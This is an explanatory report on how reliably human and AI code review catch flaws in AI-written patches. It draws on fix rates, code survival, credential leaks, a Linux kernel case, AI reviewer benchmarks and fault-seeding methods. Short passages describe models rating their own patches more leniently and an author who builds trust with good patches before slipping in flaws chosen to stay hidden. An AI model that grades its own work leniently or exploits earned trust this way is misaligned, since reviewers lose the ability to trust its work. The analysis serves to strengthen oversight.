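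Human review remains useful if reviewers notice problems that the tests used in training miss. METR's maintainers rejected most of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, so training had not removed every flaw an expert could see. A reviewer who mainly checks that the tests pass would add much less, especially if the model was rewarded in training for passing similar tests.

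## What flaws turn up in AI code after it has been accepted?

Once a project merges a patch, users run the code and other programmers build on it, so people find some of the flaws that reviewers missed. Researchers can then count the fixes and reversals. The count gives a minimum for the share of accepted patches that are flawed, because some flaws stay hidden. It doesn't give the share of flawed patches that reviewers miss, because it leaves out the flawed patches they rejected.

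### Later fixes and reversals

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched AIDev for pull requests that corrected a mistake in an earlier one. They collected fixes that were merged into the same project within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. They then used an AI model to classify whether each fix repaired a problem the earlier pull request had introduced. In one researcher's check, 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

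Over the same period, 3.7% of 2,012 AI-written pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for AI code, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. About half of the first fixes came within a week. When merged, the AI patches that later needed a fix looked much like the others, except that they tended to contain more commits than other patches in the same project.

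The true gap may be smaller, because the search probably missed more of the fixes to human code. It covered the agents' pull requests in AIDev but only a sample of the human ones, and people wrote 89% of the fixes found for human code, while agents wrote most of those found for AI code.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the AI-written lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones. AI lines received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate than human lines in the same project, after adjusting for file type. The margin of error runs from 5% to 112%, so the difference could be slight or very large. Reversals were too rare to show a clear difference.

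Xia and Miller also found that AI code changed faster, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Review may have caught problems early, but the measure includes changes of every kind, and projects that skip review may rewrite more of their code. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

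*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 11.5% of merged human pull requests in AIDev were reversed within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Kraishan searched for commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message suggesting a reversal, but describes no check that they reversed that particular pull request. In a frequently edited file, they could have undone someone else's work. Codex's low rate may also partly reflect the projects in which people used it, because at least 45% of its pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison.

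### How long the code survives

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether developers replace AI code sooner than human code, as would be expected if AI code were often too bad to keep. It followed almost 650,000 lines from 215 AIDev projects until the end of 2025. With every pull request weighted equally, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the AI-written lines and 34.5% of the human ones. Within the same projects, they modified AI lines at a rate about 17% lower than human lines.

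The result depends on how the code is weighted, because a few enormous pull requests contain much of it. One pull request by Devin contains about 42% of Devin's lines. When every line counts equally, the difference between AI and human code is no longer statistically detectable.

The same researchers later tried 88 combinations of reasonable analysis choices, such as how to track a line and what counts as a change, in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, taken together, lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and for less time in one, with no clear difference in the rest. Copilot accounted for most of the advantage. For Devin, 40 of 44 analyses showed no clear difference, though the data could not rule out quite a large one.

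The share of lines that developers changed also varied widely between projects. In one, they changed 17% of the AI-written lines and 93% of the human-written ones. In another, they changed 73% and 1%, but the AI had written only 30 lines there.

| Study | What the researchers counted | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests needing a fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
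| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with an apparent reversal within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed for any reason by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |

AI code can go unchanged as long as human code and still need more bug fixes, because most changes aren't bug fixes. Developers may rewrite good code to add a feature, or leave bad code alone because they don't want to touch it. How long code goes unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers were right to accept it.

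### Leaked credentials

Programmers sometimes put a password or an access key directly into code. If the project is public, anyone who finds the password or key can use it. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched for such credentials and other security problems in 4,022 of AIDev's AI-written pull requests that changed sensitive files, such as shell scripts and the settings for automated builds.

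Two language models flagged suspicious code in 38.9% of the pull requests. Most of the warnings concerned less urgent problems, such as a script that installs software without specifying an exact version. In a check against human labels, about 91% of the warnings were correct, and the models found about 78% of the problems.

The models flagged 294 possible credentials. Sakib and colleagues report in a poster that they labelled 272 of these and judged 74 to be genuine. People had introduced 50 of the 74 (67.6%), and agents had introduced the other 24. People or automated tools had reported 14 before the code was accepted, and Sakib and colleagues count the remaining 60 (81.1%) as missed by both automated and human review.

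This is a poor result for the review process. A reviewer can often recognise a credential from a single changed line, without understanding the rest of the program, and security scanners look for this kind of mistake. The poster attributes all 14 reports to automated tools, so it contains no example of a human reviewer reporting the problem.

However, the 81.1% figure combines credentials that a reviewer overlooked with those that no reviewer saw, because many pull requests in AIDev have no recorded human review. It therefore doesn't measure how often an expert who reads the code misses a credential. Some of the 60 may not have been missed. A chart on the poster labels them "Silently Removed", and someone who quietly removes a credential has probably noticed it. A sensible reviewer might also avoid mentioning a working password in a public comment. Even if every classification is right, with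 only 74 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 88%.

The study doesn't show that people leak credentials more often than agents do, which would require knowing how much of the code in these files each of them wrote. People's rate per line would be about eight times the agents' if they wrote 20% of the code, but about half the agents' if they wrote 80%. Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may become less vigilant when they work with agents, but they had no comparison group of people working without agents.

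Kraishan found text resembling hard-coded credentials in 0.9% of AI-written pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. But the search used simple text patterns and didn't check whether the credentials were real. Only 27% of the credentials labelled by Sakib and colleagues were real.

### A language model's patch in Linux 6.15

In March 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin sent a patch, *tracing* (2025), to the maintainers of Linux's tracing code, which records what the kernel is doing. The patch replaced a hand-written hash table, a structure for looking up data quickly, with the kernel's standard version, adding seven lines and removing 12. Its description explained the change but didn't mention AI.

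Levin posted the first version of the patch on 19 March and a revised one four days later. Steven Rostedt, who maintains the tracing code, accepted the patch, and it became part of Linux 6.15. That June, Levin told a conference audience that a language model had written the entire patch, including the description. Corbet (2025) reports in the LWN article *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that Levin had reviewed and tested the code.

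A reader found a mistake the day the article appeared. The old code marked the table with `__read_mostly`, a hint for storing rarely changed data in a particular part of the kernel's memory for speed. The new code dropped the hint, and the patch description didn't mention it. Levin and Rostedt had both missed this, although Levin had written the standard hash table that the patch used.

Rostedt learned from Corbet's article that a language model had written the patch. He had suspected that some automatic tool was involved and had considered asking. In the comments on the article, he wrote that he would have examined the patch more closely had he known. He had been less careful because he trusted Levin, the supposed author. Posting as nevets in *ReviewGPT* (2025), he explained that he hadn't expected Levin to remove the hint without saying so.

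The mistake was minor. Another reader pointed out that the hint affects only performance and that removing it might be an improvement. Rostedt agreed that the kernel could probably do without it, since this part of the tracing code doesn't need to be fast, but thought the removal belonged in a separate patch. He called the missing hint a "red herring" and said the real issue was transparency. Levin thought readers were making too much of it, and noted that developers had been submitting patches made by other tools for more than a decade. Rostedt replied that those patches normally name the tool.

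The mistake wasn't unique to AI either. Levin's *tracing output* (2012) had proposed nearly the same change more than 12 years earlier, before language models could write such code, and it removed the same hint. Rostedt approved that version 37 minutes after Levin posted it. The language model may have learned the mistake from the old patch, which was public, or made it independently. Rostedt might have caught it in 2025 if he had known AI was involved, but the only evidence for this is his own statement, made after he knew what was wrong.

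### Why known defects are an imperfect check

People found the mistake in Levin's patch after three months, and only because a conference talk drew attention to it. Other flaws take much longer to find. By September 2025, Linux developers had labelled more than 600 fixes as correcting code that was already there when the kernel's current version history began in 2005.

Some flaws may never be noticed. For example, users have little reason to complain about a performance fix that brings no speed-up, because the program still works. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a study that ran automatic analysis tools on AI-written code and then checked whether the problems they found were still in the latest version. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 22.7% of the problems were still there.

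Researchers also have trouble tracing a later fix to the patch that made it necessary. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of merged AI pull requests were followed by a fix to one of the same files, but only 4.5% were followed by a fix for the pull request's own mistake. Counting every fix to the same files would therefore overstate the problem about fivefold. An early change may also complete unfinished work rather than repair a mistake. Rahman and colleagues sampled 20 occasions when Devin modified its own code and found that 14 were part of the original pull request's work.

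Estimates of how much corrective maintenance AI code receives can depend on how researchers classify the purpose of each change. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own data, AI code received 32% less corrective maintenance than human code when they classified changes mainly by keywords, but 37% more when they used language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. The language models' labels matched human labels much better than the keyword labels did, which slightly favours Xia and Miller's result.

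It isn't always clear whether a person or an AI wrote the code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) points out that studies relying on authorship signatures measure only the AI use that developers disclose. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several methods to find 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for Claude Code's account would have found 3.3% of them. If a study counts undisclosed AI code as human-written, AI and human code will look more alike than they are.

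What turns up after acceptance also depends on where the code is. A flaw in a program with a million users will probably be found sooner than the same flaw in a program with ten. Agents also work on different code than people do. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, code from agents other than Devin was more often in new files and test files than human code was, and developers tend to modify those files later.

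Suppose an agent and a group of people each contribute 1,000 accepted patches, and 100 in each set are flawed. The agent works on a heavily used part of the program, where each hidden flaw has a 10% chance of being found each month. The people work on a less used part, where the chance is 5%.

| | Flawed patches | Known after six months | Known after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's patches, popular code | 100 | 47 | 100 |
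| People's patches, quiet code | 100 | 26 | 95 |

After six months, the agent's patches seem almost twice as bad as the other set, although both sets are equally flawed. If only 56 of the agent's patches had been flawed, both sets would have had 26 known defects, and the counts would not have reflected the agent's better work. After five years the counts are nearly accurate, but the agent that wrote the patches will be long out of date.

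### The comparisons that hold up best

Comparing AI and human code from the same project over the same period removes much of the difference in popularity, although some parts of a project still get more use than others. Two studies, one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and one by Xia and Miller, made this comparison and found more bug fixes to AI code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also checked that each fix repaired the patch in question. Together, the studies are moderate evidence that the AI code that projects accepted in 2025 and early 2026 needed somewhat more fixing than the human code around it. They don't show that AI authorship was the cause, because neither could compare people and agents doing the same tasks.

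The survival results also give fairly solid evidence on one point: code from Copilot and the other supervised agents looked no shorter-lived than human code by almost any reasonable measure in Rahman and colleagues' study. Kraishan's reversal rates are much weaker evidence, because they mix different projects and may count reversals of other patches.

Researchers can avoid the problem of late discovery by searching all the code themselves, as Sakib and colleagues did for credentials. Xia and Miller ran the same security scanner on every commit and found 14% more problems per line in AI code than in human code, and serious problems were 51% more common. Kraishan searched for text patterns and flagged a smaller share of AI-written pull requests (2.9%) than of human ones (4.6%). The studies covered different periods and agents, and one counted problems per line while the other counted affected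 pull requests. Both methods also find only the kinds of flaw they were designed to recognise, so it remains unclear whether accepted AI code has more vulnerabilities than accepted human code.

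## What would make acceptance stronger evidence?

An approval is stronger evidence if the reviewer misses fewer flaws, and easier to interpret if someone has measured how many the reviewer misses. The usual way to catch more flaws is to ask for a second opinion.

In the original example, 10% of patches are flawed, and the reviewer accepts half of those and rejects 20% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 patches, the reviewer accepts 50 flawed and 720 sound ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks these 770, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second accepts 25 of the flawed patches and 576 of the sound ones. The flawed share then falls from 6.5% to 4.2%. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the share stays at 6.5% and the second approval adds no evidence.

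Two readers' verdicts can be far from independent even if neither knows the other's. Suppose half of the flaws are easy to see and each reader misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard to see and each reader misses 90%. Each reader still misses half of all flaws. But 45 of the 50 flawed patches that the first reader accepts have a hard flaw, and the second reader accepts most of those too. In total, both readers accept 41 flawed patches. The second reader also rejects 144 sound patches, so the flawed share of accepted patches is 6.6%, slightly worse than with one reader.

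A project gains more from a second reader with different knowledge, such as a security specialist, than from one with the same habits as the first. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found hardly more than two. We would expect this result if the defects that remain after two readings are hard for almost everyone to find.

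### AI as the second reader

Adding an AI reviewer is cheap, and some companies already let coding agents review their own work. But if a model writes a flaw because of a gap in its knowledge, the same gap may keep it from noticing the flaw.

A model may also go easier on code it has just written. For *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write patches for real software problems and rate them for correctness, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the user presented the patch. In a new conversation, models rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated patches later in the conversation where they had written them, and to 89% when they wrote and rated them in the same response. In one test with insecure code, the model was five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation implied that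 the model had written it. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference.

Other studies found less of a problem. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program can verify that the correction is right, and found little or no such resistance. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that reviewing in a new session raised a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms only from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could be chance. Starting a new session is still a sensible precaution because it takes very little effort.

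Having a different model review the work is a bigger change than starting a new session with the same one. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. In a new session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 of those Claude had found. Together the two models found 85 errors, compared with 64 for two Claude sessions.

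But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a clear difference. The two models also weren't independent. They found 35 errors in common, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would have shared about 24. The study is also weaker because a program decided which comments matched which errors, and because Song could not check the Claude records against the model's original output.

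### How much do AI reviewers find?

In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Two recent benchmarks use real bugs, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 such pull requests from Python projects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged the tool by the usefulness of its comments would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

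Newer models do much better on the other benchmark, which has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that Claude Opus 5 named the known bug among its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

This benchmark also provides evidence on whether people and AI miss the same bugs. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. If its mistakes were unrelated to people's, the two rates should be similar. Bugs that people miss seem to be harder for the AI too, but it still found most of them, so it could be a valuable second reviewer.

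That conclusion needs some caution because the second group contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. On a large company's private code, which the models could not have seen, performance fell by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs there also required knowledge of the wider project. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that existing AI tools also missed many defects in long reviews, where the evidence emerged over several rounds of discussion and revision.

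We can't calculate the risk in an accepted patch from these scores, because every pull request in both benchmarks contained a bug. An AI that objected to every pull request could score well, but it would be useless for deciding which ones to accept.

### Testing a reviewer with known flaws

A project can test its own reviewers as the detection experiments did, by planting known flaws in some patches. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM described this technique, called fault seeding, in 1972.

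Suppose a reviewer receives 200 patches, 20 of them with a planted flaw, and reports 15 of the planted flaws. The estimated miss rate is 25%, and the other 180 patches show how often the reviewer rejects sound work. With 20 planted flaws, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If the reviewer missed 50 of 200 planted flaws, the range would narrow to about 19–32%.

Mills used the same count to estimate how many natural flaws remain. If a reviewer finds 15 of the 20 planted flaws and six natural ones, those six are probably about 75% of the natural flaws too. That would make eight in total, with two still undiscovered.

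This works only if planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested that assumption on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Planted and natural errors both ranged from easy to very hard to expose. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to expose, so a project can't make a fair test just by planting the right mixture of types. Occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one. The experiment measured how hard the errors were to expose by running the programs, which may differ from how hard they are to find by reading the code.

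Testing reviewers on old patches that people later found to be flawed avoids using artificial flaws, but it leaves out flaws that nobody has found. A reviewer may also remember the fix.

Whichever flaws a project uses, it should count how often reviewers correctly diagnose them, not how often they reject the code. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a reviewer that blocked an unsafe pull request because of how it displayed secret information, when the real vulnerability was a missing check on who owned the data. Counting that rejection as a success would make the reviewer look better than it was.

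The project's leaders should approve such a test in advance and make sure that nobody merges the planted flaws. The Minnesota researchers caused such anger partly because they asked no one. The planted flaws should also be fairly rare. People in visual search experiments found a larger share of the targets when targets were common, so reviewers may catch more of the flaws when one patch in ten contains one than they would at a more usual rate of one in a hundred.

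### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A project can also estimate the number of remaining flaws without planting any, by using ecologists' method for counting animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small.

With code, two people review the same patch separately. Suppose that one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12 flaws, or half of them. If that reviewer also found half of all the flaws, the 10 on the second list imply a total of 20:

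estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain.

The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the code also has 10 flaws too obscure for either reviewer to notice. The reviewers' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20, although the code has 30 flaws and 14 of them are still unfound. Reviewers also tend to find the same easy flaws, so their lists overlap more than they would if every flaw were equally hard to find, which makes their review look more complete than it is.

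Song's experiment shows how far off the estimate can be, because the number of planted errors is known. For the reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4, the formula gives (56 × 64) ÷ 35, or about 102 errors, which would leave 17 undetected. There were actually 150, and the models missed 65.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, found the same tendency in people. Estimates from several versions of the method were usually lower than the known number of defects in requirements documents. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

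False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains this with an example from ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If two of the second reviewer's 10 flaws were imaginary, the correct total would be (12 × 8) ÷ 6, or 16, instead of 20. Someone should therefore confirm every reported flaw before doing the calculation, especially if an AI reported it.

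Even a poor estimate can help a team decide whether to review the code again. In simulated two-person inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers led to better decisions than never reinspecting. The estimate is most useful when it is high. If two reviewers have found 16 confirmed flaws and the estimate is that 20 more remain, the patch needs more work, but an estimate of zero would not show that it is safe.

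### What other checks can exclude

Other methods may be better than more reading at finding the flaws that readers miss. Besides running automated tests, a project can use static analysis tools, which examine the code without running it, or a formal proof, which shows mathematically that the code meets a written specification.

| Check | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The specific failures they try to provoke | Inputs and situations that nobody thought to test |
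| Static analysis | Certain known patterns, and sometimes a whole class of errors | Most mistakes about what the program is supposed to do |
| Formal proof | Any breach of the specification, for every input the proof covers | A wrong or incomplete specification, and anything outside the proof's assumptions |
| Human review | Nothing with certainty | Whatever the reviewer overlooks or doesn't understand |

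Only 21% of reviewers noticed the unchecked quantity in Braz and colleagues' holiday program. A test that enters a negative number would expose this flaw, but someone has to think to write that test. A static analysis tool may not report the flaw, because accepting negative numbers is correct in many programs. A proof could show that the program never accepts a number outside the permitted range, but only if the specification includes a range.

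A reviewer can't offer that kind of guarantee, but may ask whether there should be a limit at all. People are also better able than the other checks to catch a patch that solves the wrong problem or a specification that is wrong.

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of finding vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used static analysis, automated attacks on the running program, planned manual tests, and free exploration by people trying to break in. Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but free exploration found more of the severe ones. Each method found some that the others missed, and the manual methods found roughly as many per hour as the automated ones, or more. The study covered only one system and did not test ordinary code review, but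 it is good evidence that different kinds of checks miss different flaws. Adding a different kind of check may therefore reduce the risk more than adding a second reader.

### From good patches to a trustworthy author

After an agent has produced many good patches, people may want to check its next one less carefully. Suppose a project has accepted 300 of its patches and no flaws have been found in them. If 1% of such patches had flaws that became known, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the rate of known flaws is therefore about 1%. For any long record without a failure, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

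However, many flaws never become known. If only 30% of them surface, an upper bound of 1% on the rate of known flaws corresponds to a bound of 3.3% on the rate of all flaws (1% ÷ 0.3). To lower the bound on all flaws to 0.1%, the project would need about 10,000 patches without a known flaw. It would also have to wait, because flaws in recently merged patches have had little time to surface.

The record also reflects both the agent and its reviewers, who may have rejected its worst patches. With the error rates in the original example, if 3.3% of accepted patches are flawed, about 5.2% of submitted patches are. A project that stopped reviewing because of the agent's good record would accept flawed patches at the higher rate.

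Both bounds assume that the next patch is like the previous 300. They no longer hold if the developer replaces the underlying model, because the new one may make different mistakes even if it is better on average. They also no longer hold if the tasks change, because correcting 300 spelling mistakes in documentation is very little evidence that an agent can change a payment system.

Deliberate flaws are a more serious problem, because an author who intends harm can earn trust with 300 good patches and then submit a bad one. Such an author would also choose flaws that are unlikely to surface. If only 1% of those flaws ever surfaced, the bound on all flaws would be 1% ÷ 0.01, or 100%, so the clean record would put no limit on how many patches could be flawed.

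Meta uses track records in a way that avoids some of these problems. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes go in without human review. Some of the changes it assesses come from an AI agent that follows fixed sets of instructions, each for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. RADAR assesses each set's record separately, so a good record on one task doesn't count toward another. Over the previous 60 days, a set must have produced enough changes to judge, none of them may have caused a production incident, and people must have reversed or rejected few of them. But the 60-day window could include work by an older model, and the record would not reveal a flaw designed to stay hidden.

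### Should people keep reading every patch?

The Linux kernel requires a person to review all AI-generated code. This rule is about accountability, and the kernel's developers have not published measurements showing that it reduces flaws. A person can also be accountable for code without reading it. *Is Code Review Going Away?*, from Convective, a consultancy that builds software with AI agents, recommends automated checks on every change and one named person responsible for the decision to release it. If that person hasn't read the code, they have less basis for the decision.

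Others defend human review for what it catches or teaches. Pereira and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that AI reviewers should help people, not decide what gets merged. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also argues that people are needed, because even the best AI reviewer missed more than 20% of the bugs people had found. Both arguments depend on current error rates, which have been falling quickly.

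In *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), Houck, a researcher at the software analytics company DX, worries that automating review would lose its other benefits, such as spreading knowledge through a team. Houck also reports that the median pull request has grown by 64%. This is stronger evidence that reviewers are overloaded than that they should keep reading everything. Dudycz, who has never much liked pull requests, argues in *Make the change easy, then make the easy change* (2026) that nobody should remove review before understanding what it is for.

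In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Rachel Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes keeping human review mainly for risky changes. Under this policy, which Laycock calls "review by exception", human review would cover sensitive security boundaries, major design changes and anything the team feels unsure about. Laycock replies to Houck that people learn more by designing and programming together than by reading finished code. The argument is based on professional experience rather than measurements.

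Meta has the most data for this position. Its RADAR system had examined more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers reversed the merged changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and the merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR is designed to select safe changes, so we would expect low rates even if its checks added nothing. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Through selection alone, the other 90% would cause incidents at about one-fourteenth of the rate of the flagged changes. The results show that Meta can identify changes that rarely cause trouble, but not whether human review would have made those changes safer.

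The most radical position is that other checks should replace human review. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes the "software factory" model, in which nobody writes or reads the code and automated checks decide whether it is good enough. Cate says most teams are in a harder position because people and AI work on the same code. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, is trying to work without reading any code, relying on tests, guardrails and monitoring. Martin admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading, but treats not reading as a constraint that forces better checks. This evidence comes from one programmer's experience. Honeycomb's experience is somewhat more encouraging, because its incidents per change stayed roughly constant after its engineers reduced their supervision, but the company did not stop all human review.

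These positions differ mainly on how many serious flaws people still catch that the other checks would miss. A team that exempts low-risk changes from human review could measure this by sending a random 5% of them to reviewers anyway, and could plant some flaws to check that the reviewers are attentive. If the reviewers do well on the planted flaws but find almost nothing else in several hundred such changes, the team has a good reason to stop reading that kind of change.
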